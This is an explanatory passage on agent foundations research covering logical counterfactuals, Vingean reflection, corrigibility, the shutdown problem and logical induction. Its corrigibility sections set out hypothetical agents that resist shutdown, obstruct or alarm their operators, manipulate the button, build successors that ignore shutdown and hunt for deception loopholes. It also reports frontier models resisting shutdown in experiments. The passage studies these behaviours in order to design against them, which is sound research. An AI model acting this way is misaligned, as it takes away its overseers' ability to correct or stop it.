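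A theory of logical counterfactuals would therefore have to specify which facts change along with the output and which stay the same. If the agent cooperates, an exact copy should too, and presumably so should the same algorithm written in a different programming language. An agent that matches it 98% of the time should probably also cooperate. The scandal, however, should stay the same.

By 2014, Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and others had made some progress by designing agents that read each other's code and cooperate if they can prove suitable things about each other. These agents could cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma without letting others exploit them. The general problem remained open in *Embedded Agency* (2019), where Demski and Scott Garrabrant found that an agent still goes wrong in some cases even if its designers force it to try every action occasionally. They argued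 that correct answers look easy to a theorist because the theorist stands outside the problem and can swap one agent for another, while the agent has to find the answer from inside the problem.

### Vingean reflection and the Löbian obstacle

Soares and Fallenstein thought it likely that people would first build a generally intelligent system, which would then improve itself or build a cleverer one. The result would depend on how well the first system could judge its successors. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduced the supporting paper on the subject, also stressed this point. Soares and Fallenstein called reasoning about such successors *Vingean reflection*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who emphasised how hard it is for people to predict a mind cleverer than their own. A parent system cannot check its successor by working out everything it will do, because if it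 could, the successor would be no cleverer than the parent. The parent has to rely on general facts about how the successor reasons.

They studied the problem using formal proof, which engineers already use when they need very high confidence in software such as autopilots. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe a simple agent that has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component suggests alternatives, and the agent acts on a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof that it is at least as good as the default. People can see that this agent never does worse than its default, as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

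Suppose that the agent now considers building a successor with the same design and the same proof system. It needs to reason as those people did: the successor acts only on what it can prove, and what it can prove is true. To do this, it must accept the principle

Provable(*S*) → *S*

for every statement *S* that a certain action is at least as good as the default. Provable(*S*) means that the proof system has a proof of *S*, and the arrow means "if … then". The principle looks harmless. But by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that proves it for some statement *S* can also prove *S* itself. The argument goes as follows.

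1. Construct a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *L* has a proof, then *S*", or Provable(*L*) → *S*. Kurt Gödel's technique of coding sentences as numbers makes this kind of self-reference possible.
2. Suppose that *L* has a proof. Then the system can also prove Provable(*L*) → *S*, because this is equivalent to *L*. It can check the proof of *L* too, so it proves Provable(*L*). From these two results it proves *S*.
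3. The system can carry out the reasoning of step 2 for itself. It therefore proves Provable(*L*) → Provable(*S*).
4. By the principle of trust, Provable(*S*) → *S*. Combining this with step 3 gives Provable(*L*) → *S*.
5. But this is equivalent to *L*, so the system has just proved *L*.
6. It can check that proof as well, so it proves Provable(*L*). By step 4, it proves *S*.

The argument works for any statement *S*. A system that accepted the principle for all statements would prove that 0 = 1. An agent that accepted it only for statements about its actions would prove that every action, including the most destructive, is at least as good as doing nothing, and its untrusted component could get anything approved. Without the principle, the agent cannot approve even an obviously safe rewrite of its own code. This is the *Löbian obstacle*, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described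 in 2013.

Too much trust causes trouble even in informal reasoning. Imagine an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button at some point. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a good argument that someone will press it later. Either way the goal is safe, so it waits. It is then in the same position at the next step, and it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares called this the *procrastination paradox*. An agent that uses standard set theory and has no principle of trust cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button at once.

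One partial solution uses a series of proof systems, each of which trusts the one below. System 0 is standard set theory, system 1 adds the principle that whatever system 0 proves is true, and each later system does the same for the one before it. An agent that uses system 7 can approve a successor that uses system 6, but after seven rewrites it is using system 0 and has to stop. Fallenstein and Soares also describe a better result, an infinite sequence in which each system trusts the next one up, so the rewrites never have to end. The trust covers only certain statements, including "the AI does not destroy the world at any time" if a computer could simulate the environment.

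Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had another method, later renamed *model polymorphism*. Their agent's proof system contains an unspecified number *k*. The agent trusts its successor's proofs if *k* is greater than zero, with *k* − 1 in place of *k*. Seen from outside, *k* can be as large as anyone likes, so the chain of successors can be too. It is unclear what *k* would mean to the agent. (Open Philanthropy's reviewers later assessed a paper that implements reflection in a theorem prover.)

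*Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a MIRI summer workshop, says that model polymorphism and one version of the infinite sequence avoid both the obstacle and the paradox. Both approaches still had serious gaps. For example, an agent might prove a difficult theorem, write it in a notebook and find the note a week later. It would know that it had once proved the theorem, but under most of the designs it could not conclude from this that the theorem was true. Agents based on an infinite sequence also had to rewrite themselves at every step so that their earlier versions could still trust them.

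Real AI systems do not run on formal proof, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. This removes the original obstacle but does not show that such agents can trust themselves. A probabilistic system by Christiano and others ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same way.

In March 2025 Demski and colleagues sketched some positive results for agents that maximise expected utility and follow UDT. They knew of no published theorem of this kind for such agents. They showed that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, provided that only its outward behaviour affects how well it does. They were dissatisfied with this result because such an agent never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot predict. For an agent that makes one decision at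 a time, they had to assume that it never gets trapped in poor coordination with itself, an assumption they called "bold and unjustifiable".

### Value learning

Even a perfectly reliable agent needs a goal, and Soares and Fallenstein thought that nobody could write out human intentions in full. They suggested that an agent could learn them from examples, much as programs learn to recognise cats in pictures. Suppose the examples label scenes of happy people as good and scenes of suffering people as bad. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, and an agent following it might build vast numbers of smiling mechanical dolls. The agent would need to notice what its examples had left open and ask its operators about important ambiguities, such as whether the figures have to be real people, but not trivial ones, such as whether there has to be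 a breeze. It would also need a way to extract the operators' preferences from its model of them that kept working as the model became more accurate. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goal from their behaviour, was a start. The operators could not answer some questions themselves, such as what they would want if they were better people, and Soares and Fallenstein left these mostly to philosophy.

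### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Operators will probably get an agent's goal wrong at first and need to change it, but an agent that maximises a utility function has a reason to prevent the change. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) asked how to build an agent without that reason.

They rejected two simple answers. One was to make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it would keep learning from people. But an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and unsure what produces it, might study whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. The other answer was to penalise deception and manipulation. But an agent that gains from misleading its operators would then search for ways to do so that the definition of "deception" did not cover. Even if the search failed,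 they argued, the designers would have built a machine that was looking for ways to harm them.

To make the problem precise, they reduced it to a button that tells the agent to shut down. They looked for a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if its operators press the button.
2. It does not try to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It does not press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
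4. It builds other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An obvious approach is to score the agent on its task if nobody presses the button and give it a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does, but the reward is hard to choose. Suppose that normal work is worth 10 and leaves a 50% chance that the operators press the button. The agent could spend some effort obstructing them, which lowers the value of its work to 9 and the chance to 10%, or spend the same effort alarming them, which raises the chance to 90%. The last three columns show the agent's expected utility with three different rewards.

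| Action | Value of the work | Chance of a press | Payment 0 | Payment 10 | Payment 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work normally | 10 | 50% | 5.0 | **10.0** | 15.0 |
| Obstruct the operators | 9 | 10% | **8.1** | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Alarm the operators | 9 | 90% | 0.9 | 9.9 | **18.9** |

With no reward for shutdown, the agent does best by obstructing its operators. With a reward of 20, it does best by frightening them into shutting it down, which might involve real harm. Any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 makes it work normally, but this range can change. If an unexpected success raises the value of normal work to 100 and of work with obstruction to 99, a reward of 10 gives 55 for working normally and 90.1 for obstructing.

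The payment therefore has to change with the agent's prospects. Armstrong, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had suggested how to do this in a report that *Utility indifference*, an article on LessWrong, describes as the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent that takes action *a* and then sees a press receives its ordinary score for shutting down plus a compensating payment of

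*f*(*a*) = E[task score | no press, *a*] − E[shutdown score | press, *a*]

where E stands for the expected value. The first term gives the agent everything it could have expected from its task. The second cancels what it expects to score for shutting down. Its total expectation is then the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so the chance of a press drops out of its calculations. In the example, normal work is worth 10 and both kinds of manipulation are worth 9. The agent will not pay even the smallest cost to make a press more or less likely. It also shuts down when the press comes, because by then the payment is fixed and only the shutdown score is left to improve.

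This agent still fails the fourth condition. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines. It gets 9 points of task value from machines that stop on command and 10 from machines that ignore the button. Its shutdown score is 0 if the machines stop and −1,000 if they keep running. For machines that stop, the compensating term is 9 − 0 = 9, so the agent's total after a press is 0 + 9 = 9. For machines that keep running, the term is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so the total is −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. The term cancels the whole penalty, so the agent builds the machines that ignore the button.

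Compensation also gives the agent a reason to manage the news. Before any press, it behaves exactly like an agent that believes there will be no press. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button then stayed unpressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent's expected score given no press rises to 10, and the compensation for a press rises to match. The agent builds the arm, which breaks the third condition. If it could not reach the button, it might commit itself to doing something destructive after every bad outcome, so that its operators would press the button for it.

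Soares and colleagues thought that a better theory of counterfactuals might cure this fault, which resembles the evidential agent's mistake with the letter. They were less hopeful about fixing machines that ignore the button, because the compensation that causes this fault is central to the method. The fourth and fifth conditions also conflict. An agent that pursues its normal goal until someone presses the button will not use any resources to keep its successors obedient, while one that protects shutdown above all else might waste huge resources on repeatedly checking that shutdown still works. It is also hard to define "shut down" for an agent that is halfway through constructing a building.

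### Later work on the shutdown problem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proved further theorems about how hard the problem is. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley proposes to solve it with incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes the agent neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. In Thornley's 2025 version, the agent compares only futures of the same length, so it has no reason to give anything up for a longer one by avoiding shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that this can make the agent worse at its task, and that the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. The paper shows how to convert any goal into one that meets all of the 2015 conditions except obedience in successors, and adds an extension to cover successors.

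*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a positive result and also proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet all five conditions across a broad class of environments. In these environments, the agent can shut down, tamper with its own rewards or reach disasters that its reward function wrongly scores as good. The proof sets the reward after shutdown at zero, so it counts more strongly against simple reward maximisers than against agents that receive a compensating reward.

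The positive result is that five scores can succeed where one cannot. In order of priority, they cover deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure of deference. Suppose the task score lies between −10 and 10 and has a weight of 1. Nayebi's conditions are then satisfied by weights of 43 for deference, 22 for truthfulness and 21 for avoiding irreversible effects, with a weight between 22 and 43 for the off switch. If the agent acts without waiting for a person's approval, its deference score falls from 1 to −1, so it loses 86 points. The most it could gain from truthfulness, irreversible effects and the task combined is 44 + 21 + 20 = 85.

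Nayebi proves that an agent with these scores is corrigible in a single round of a game with an off switch. Over many rounds, and for agents that create other agents, Nayebi proves a limit on the chance of a violation, even if the agent has learned its scores imperfectly. These results go further than what Soares and colleagues had in 2015, but they depend on designers being able to train scores for truthfulness and irreversible effects that stay accurate in new situations, which is a large part of what made the problem hard. Nayebi also proves that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever break the conditions after an attacker has modified it, though checks over a limited period are feasible. A corrigible agent can still do more harm than good unless its operators are alert enough to switch it off when they should.

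Researchers still disagree about which conditions to impose. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent must never bring about its own shutdown, because people might want an agent to encourage them to stop it if it was about to cause a catastrophe. It also replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request and lets the right response depend on the circumstances.

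By 2026 researchers were also studying the problem experimentally. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish found that unfinished tasks lead some frontier language models to resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which cites their work, introduces a way to turn any record of an AI agent's actions into a test of how the agent responds to being shut down.

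## What is logical induction, and what does it prove?

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and three colleagues, all at MIRI, presented it as a partial solution to logical uncertainty, one of the four reliability topics in the 2014 agenda. In a document that Open Philanthropy published, MIRI said it pursued the topic because a theory of reasoning under limited deduction would make it easier to design AI systems whose reasoning people understood in a principled way.

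### Why ordinary probability is not enough

Someone who knows exactly which program a computer runs can still be unsure of its output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss they did not see, or they may know the input but not have done the calculation, for instance if the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Reasoning alone can resolve the second kind of uncertainty but not the first.

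Ordinary probability theory can express only the doubt about the coin. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, it follows from arithmetic alone, so any true statement of arithmetic implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Therefore

P(φ) ≥ P(1 + 1 = 2) = 1.

If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives P(φ) = 0. A sensible person who had not computed the digit would say 10%, but that answer is never possible under the theory. The statistician I. J. Good knew of this problem by 1950.

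The standard defence of the probability rules has the same flaw. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone who breaks the rules will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has computed one digit of π can win money for certain from someone who has not. To be safe from every such bookmaker, a person would have to know all the consequences of what they already know. *Embedded Agency* asks what makes reasoning about mathematics good, if not immunity to bad bets.

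One repair is to apply the rule about A and B only after somebody proves that A implies B. But this doesn't specify what the probabilities should be before the proof, which is when they are useful. Garrabrant and colleagues gave the example of Yitang Zhang's bound on the gaps between prime numbers. His result tempted them to put more confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but no theory let them work out how much more.

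### Two partial solutions, April 2016

MIRI's researchers had already proposed a minimum standard for any quick method of assigning probabilities, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015). They named it after Benford's law, by which about 30% of the numbers in many lists begin with a 1. A method passes if it learns to give roughly that probability to claims that a number far too large to compute begins with a 1.

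In April 2016, MIRI's researchers released two papers that each solved part of the problem, and Open Philanthropy's reviewers assessed both later that year. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) dealt with logical relations between sentences. Probabilities are *coherent* if they give every theorem probability 1 and add up correctly for sentences that exclude each other. No program can output coherent probabilities for all of arithmetic, but in 2012 Abram Demski had found a program whose outputs approach coherence over time. Approaching coherence was too weak a requirement to be useful, because a program can meet it while giving arbitrary probabilities to a claim about a calculation until it finishes the calculation.

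A stricter standard adds conditions on any series of sentences that a program can write out in *polynomial time*, which means that the time it needs to reach the *n*th sentence grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. If the program writes out triples of sentences, and exactly one sentence in each triple is provably true, the reasoner's probabilities for the *n*th triple at step *n* must add up to a total that approaches 1. The probability of a contradiction must also approach 0, and the probabilities must converge whenever each sentence in a series implies the next.

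These conditions imply that some theorems must have high probabilities long before anyone could check their proofs. Suppose that a program quickly writes out theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, whose proofs become impractically long. If each theorem is grouped with two copies of a contradiction, exactly one of the three sentences is true, so their probabilities must approach a total of 1. The contradiction's probability approaches 0, so the probability of φₙ at step *n* must approach 1.

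The method that met these conditions samples random programs and reads their outputs as lists of claims. It adds a program's claims to a growing theory if they are consistent with it, and discards the program otherwise. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. At step *n*, the computable version runs about 2ⁿ programs for 2ⁿ steps each and looks for contradictions with proofs up to 2ⁿ long. At step 30, it runs about a billion programs for a billion steps each. Even so, the researchers had no reason to expect it to give a probability of 10% to the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7.

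The other paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), took up patterns of that kind. It describes a learner that sees the results of small calculations and has to predict the results of much larger ones. The learner can consult a pool of forecasters and must find out which to follow. Larger calculations take longer, so it waits longer and longer to find out which forecasters were right.

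A series of coin tosses shows why this matters. The learner predicts the first toss once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on, and sees each result only after making all its predictions for that toss. The best forecaster always says 50%, while a gambler always says that heads is certain. The penalty is the square of the error, so the best forecaster loses 0.25 points on every prediction, and the gambler loses 0 if the toss lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. If the first three tosses land tails, the gambler loses 111 points and the best forecaster 27.75. If the fourth then lands heads, the best forecaster's losses rise by 250 to 277.75, while the gambler's stay at 111. The gambler now looks far better, and this can happen again with every new toss.

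Their algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a series of predictions, each made after the result of the previous one came in. In the example, this leaves at most one prediction per toss, so a lucky guess counts only once. EvOp scores each forecaster by its worst comparison with any rival, with a handicap for forecasters further down its list, and follows the one with the best score. They proved that when chance produces the results, EvOp eventually does as well as any forecaster in the pool that makes the best possible predictions. They had no guarantee for pools without such a forecaster, and they described their bounds on how long EvOp takes as "very, very weak".

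MIRI's researchers did not yet see how to reconcile logical consistency with statistical learning. The random programs in *Inductive Coherence* assert sentences as true, and a single contradiction disqualifies a program, so no program can be rewarded for a forecast of 10%. EvOp scores probabilities, but only when a result arrives. No result ever arrives for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, though logical relations connect those sentences too.

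Garrabrant and colleagues built logical induction on the idea that a betting market can use information about both logical relations and frequencies. If prices violate a logical relation or fail to reflect a frequency, a trader can profit from the error.

### The market and the criterion

The construction begins with a *deductive process*, a list of proved sentences that grows every day. On day *n* the list might contain every sentence that can be proved in at most *n* characters from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price Pₙ(φ) of 0.75 means that on day *n* the reasoner considers φ 75% likely.

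A *trader* is a program that writes out a strategy each day for buying and selling shares at the reasoner's prices. It can sell shares it does not own, collecting the price and owing $1 if the sentence is true. Only *efficiently computable* traders count, meaning those that produce their strategy for day *n* in polynomial time. A trader's orders may depend on current and past prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in an order.

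Many shares never pay out, because the axioms leave some sentences undecided. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every *plausible world*. A plausible world is any way of labelling sentences true or false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and labels every theorem on that day's list true. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, across all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

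A market, which is a sequence of prices, satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A market that meets this criterion is called a *logical inductor*.

Suppose that φ and its negation each cost $0.60. A trader sells one share of each and collects $1.20. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in any plausible world, so the trader owes $1.00 and keeps $0.20. This works whichever sentence is true, even if no one ever finds out which. If the prices stay at $0.60 and the trader repeats this every day, it has $0.20*n* after *n* days. Its profit grows without limit, so the prices violate the criterion. The criterion does permit temporary errors. If the prices are wrong for only 30 days, the trader makes $6 and then has nothing more to gain.

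Other traders have to take some risk. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 and the sentence joins the list of theorems on day 100. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $49.50 by day 99, and could lose all of it in a plausible world where the sentence is false. From day 100, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so each share is worth 50 cents more than it cost. By day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead and has never risked more than $49.50.

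The logical induction criterion is a weaker form of immunity to Dutch books. Ramsey and de Finetti wanted protection from every bookmaker, including one who knew all of mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no bookmaker who calculates in polynomial time can cause unlimited losses.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for every deductive process, a computer program can produce prices that meet the criterion. Their algorithm withstands infinitely many traders by merging them into one.

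The algorithm begins by listing the traders. No general method can tell whether a program always runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pairing of a program with a polynomial time limit. A program that exceeds its limit makes no trade that day. The list includes every efficient trader at least once, and the *k*th trader becomes active on day *k*, so only finitely many are active on any day.

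The algorithm then caps each trader's losses. For each whole number *b*, it makes a copy of the trader with a budget of *b* dollars. It scales down any order that could push the copy's losses beyond *b* in some plausible world. If the original trader's losses ever reach *b*, the copy stops trading for good.

Next it combines all the copies into a single trading firm, in which the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Multiplying each copy's budget by its weight and adding up gives the most that the firm can lose:

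Σ 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × *b* = 2 dollars,

where the sum runs over all traders *k* and all budgets *b*. If some trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could too, since a trader whose risk is limited needs only a finite budget. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 on all the others, so the firm would also exploit the market. The algorithm therefore needs to defeat only the firm.

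To do that, it looks for prices at which the firm cannot profit. For example, suppose a firm trades in one sentence, at price *p*, on behalf of two traders. One values the sentence at 0.90 and orders 2 × (0.90 − *p*) shares, where a negative order is a sale. The other values it at 0.30 and orders 0.30 − *p* shares. The firm's total order is 2.1 − 3*p*, which is zero when *p* = 0.70. At that price the first trader buys 0.4 shares and the second sells 0.4, so the firm as a whole can neither gain nor lose.

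With many sentences, the order for each may depend on the prices of all the others, and it is less obvious that suitable prices exist. The algorithm relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Here a point in the cube is a list of prices. The map raises each price by the number of shares that the firm would buy, or lowers it by the number that the firm would sell, and stops at 0 or 1:

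new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares ordered)).

If the map leaves a price unchanged, the firm either orders no shares, buys at a price of 1, or sells at a price of 0. It cannot make money in any of these cases.

Since the exact prices may not be fractions, the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n* in any world. Those gains add up to at most $1, so the firm does not exploit the market. It follows that no efficient trader does.

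This argument requires orders to be continuous. Gödel's coding technique can produce a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 0.50. A trader that bought the sentence below 0.50 and sold it at any other price would trade at every price. A continuous order that changes from buying to selling must be zero at some price.

The design resembles Solomonoff's ideal predictor. Solomonoff gave weights to programs and discarded those that made wrong predictions, while in logical induction bad traders use up their budgets and stop affecting prices. *Embedded Agency* describes logical induction as an early attempt at a counterpart to Solomonoff's theory that includes mathematical uncertainty.

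### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of the theorems in a similar way. They suppose that the prices lack some desirable property, then describe an efficient trader that would exploit the prices.

Convergence is the simplest case. If the price of φ kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60 forever, a trader could repeatedly buy one share below 0.40 and sell it above 0.60. The trader would gain at least 0.20 per cycle and never hold more than one share. So every price must converge to a limit, P∞(φ).

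These limiting prices are coherent. Theorems have a limiting price of 1, refutable sentences have a limiting price of 0, and if φ and ψ exclude each other then

P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

Coherence in the limit is a modest achievement, and Demski's 2012 algorithm already had it. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) gives a starker example of how little coherence requires. It takes a complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic that a computer can approach in the limit, and assigns probability 1 to every sentence in the extension and 0 to all the rest. This assignment is coherent, but it gives probability 0 or 1 even to sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. A logical inductor gives such sentences limiting probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and simpler sentences stay further from the extremes.

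The more impressive results concern patterns that the prices pick up before the proofs arrive. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be theorems that some program can write out in polynomial time. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as *n* grows.

A very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though the axioms cannot prove this as a general rule. The claim that it does so on a particular input *n* is easy to write down, and running the program would eventually prove it. The proof of the hundredth claim might not arrive until day 1,000,000, but once the inductor has learned the pattern, it gives the claim about input *n* a high price by day *n*. Otherwise a trader could buy a share whenever the price fell below, say, 0.95, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and start again. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after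 checking enough of them.

The inductor also learns logical relationships between sentences. The sum of its prices for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" approaches 1, even while it can't tell which is true. In the limit, its prices satisfy any linear inequality that holds between the truth values of sentences, provided that a program can write out the inequalities in polynomial time. This includes the April 2016 result about triples.

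A logical inductor also learns statistical patterns, by the same criterion. Let φₙ be the claim that the *n*th digit in a certain sequence is a 7, where the sequence takes the digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function. This function grows so fast that nobody could compute more than the first few of those digits. Suppose that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subsequence where 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 0.10. In general, it approaches *p* for any sequence of claims that is unpredictable in this sense and true with frequency *p*. Each price stays near that level until the inductor has the resources to settle the claim, and then moves to 0 or 1. The π example assumes that the digits are this hard to predict, which the theorem does not prove.

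Calibration is harder to guarantee. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the things it calls 80% likely turn out to be true. A logical inductor has this property over the long run wherever the frequency of truth settles down. The frequency never settles if a single hidden digit decides whether a whole block of sentences is true and each block is ten times as long as the last. The right probability for each sentence is then 50%, yet a billion sentences in a row may turn out true. The inductor's average error is guaranteed to shrink to zero only on sentences spaced far enough apart that a polynomial-time program can learn one answer before the next prediction. Critch (2016), in seminar slides that share the paper's title, *Logical Induction*, also presented calibration as something a rational gambler needs only on bets that settle quickly enough.

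A logical inductor can also assign prices to statements about itself. In one example, each sentence in a series is true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below 0.80, and the prices approach 0.80. If they stayed noticeably lower, the sentences would all be true and traders would buy. If they stayed noticeably higher, traders would sell. The price ends up so close to 0.80 that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

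The theorems on self-trust concern later beliefs. For any date *f*(*n*) after day *n*, subject to a mild condition on how hard the date is to compute, today's price approaches the price that the inductor expects to set on that date:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[price of φₙ on day *f*(*n*)].

So the inductor never expects its probabilities to move in a predictable direction. A stronger theorem says, roughly, that if the inductor supposes it will later assign a sentence φ a probability above 95%, then on that supposition it already assigns φ a probability of at least about 95%. The Löbian obstacle prevents formal proof systems from trusting themselves in a comparable way. The theorem uses blurred thresholds to allow for paradoxical sentences, for which an inductor's current and later probabilities can rightly differ.

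This is trust in the same reasoner after it has had more time to think. The theorem does not cover trust in a successor with a different design, or how either reasoner would act on its beliefs, and the 2014 agenda needed an account of both.

Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic can still assign high probability to limited forms of that claim. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns to there being no proof of a contradiction with *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as *n* increases. The probability it assigns to there being no such proof of any length does not approach 1, because the axioms leave that question open.

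Logical inductors can also predict ordinary data if the language includes symbols for unknown 0s and 1s whose values the axioms don't determine. Up to a constant factor, the limiting prices give every finite string of these digits at least as much probability as Solomonoff's predictor does, but the reverse is false. Solomonoff's predictor gives zero probability to the set of all complete, consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, so feeding it the axioms one at a time can't produce sensible beliefs about arithmetic.

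Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind, and their algorithm has 12 of them. They had designed it only so that a computer could run it and efficient traders could not exploit it. The other ten properties followed from these two, much as many familiar rules of probability follow from immunity to Dutch books. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something real about mathematical reasoning. The researchers conceded that readers might disagree about how well the algorithm achieves a property that holds only in the limit.

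One of the missing five is that a reasoner should become certain of a general statement, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", as it sees more and eventually all of the individual cases. Philosophers have wanted this property, but no computable method can have it for every such statement and also be coherent in the limit.

### What the theorems leave out

A logical inductor's prices are guaranteed to become reasonable eventually, but not by any particular day. An inductor whose prices are all set to zero on day 23 is still a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited amount from a limited period of bad prices. The same is true if the prices are nonsense for the first million days.

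No program can calculate how long "eventually" is for every sentence. Suppose one could take any theorem φ and any level below 1, such as 0.99, and output a day after which the price of φ would stay above that level. A person could then find out whether any sentence has a proof by searching for one while watching the sentence's price. If the sentence had a proof, the search would find it. If it had none, its limiting price would be below 1, so sooner or later the price would be below some level after the day the program gave for that level. But no program can decide in general which sentences of arithmetic have proofs.

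Some slowness is unavoidable for any learner, since nobody can tell two patterns apart before the first point at which they differ. Nor does the impossibility rule out limits on the total cost of an inductor's mistakes. The algorithm's construction implies one. The firm can gain at most $1, and all the copies but one can lose at most $2 between them, so the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* can never gain more than

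3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars.

For the 20th trader on the list, with a budget of $1, the limit is about $6.3 million. If the trader wins 10 cents from each mispriced sentence, it could do so 63 million times before the prices had to improve. For the 100th trader, the limit is about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars. The order of the list is arbitrary, and a program that detects an interesting mathematical pattern would probably come much later than 100th.

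The algorithm is also far too slow to run. The traders are efficient, but the market that defeats them requires vastly more computation. To test one candidate list of prices, the algorithm calculates how the firm would fare under every assignment of true and false to the sentences the firm trades. For 300 sentences, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ assignments, and the algorithm may have to test many lists. A stricter time limit on the traders would speed up the algorithm but make the inductor less capable. Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and left the trade-off between speed and learning as an open problem.

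Finally, a logical inductor has no goals and makes no decisions, even about what to think about. An agent choosing between two plans needs good probabilities quickly for a few relevant sentences, but the algorithm cannot concentrate its effort on them. An agent might also need to work out what would happen if its own program gave an output that it does not in fact give, which is the problem of logical counterfactuals from the 2014 agenda. Garrabrant and colleagues considered whether logical inductors give reasonable answers to such questions and found the case "interesting but unclear".

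### Later work

In autumn 2016, Critch suggested that researchers could next improve the theory, for example by looking for the weakest conditions that still gave the main results. They could also use logical inductors to ask new questions about alignment, or work on other approaches. Critch expected that any other approach would eventually have to deal with logical uncertainty, explicitly or implicitly. A shorter version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, followed in July 2017. It presented the criterion and its main properties but left the proofs and the construction to the original. Later that year, a favourable review of logical induction helped persuade Open Philanthropy to give MIRI more money.

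*On Learning to Prove* (2019), by other researchers, also assigns probabilities to mathematical statements without assuming that the reasoner knows all their consequences. It describes its aim as identical to that of logical induction but its method as the opposite. Logical induction still requires perfect logical knowledge, but only in the limit.

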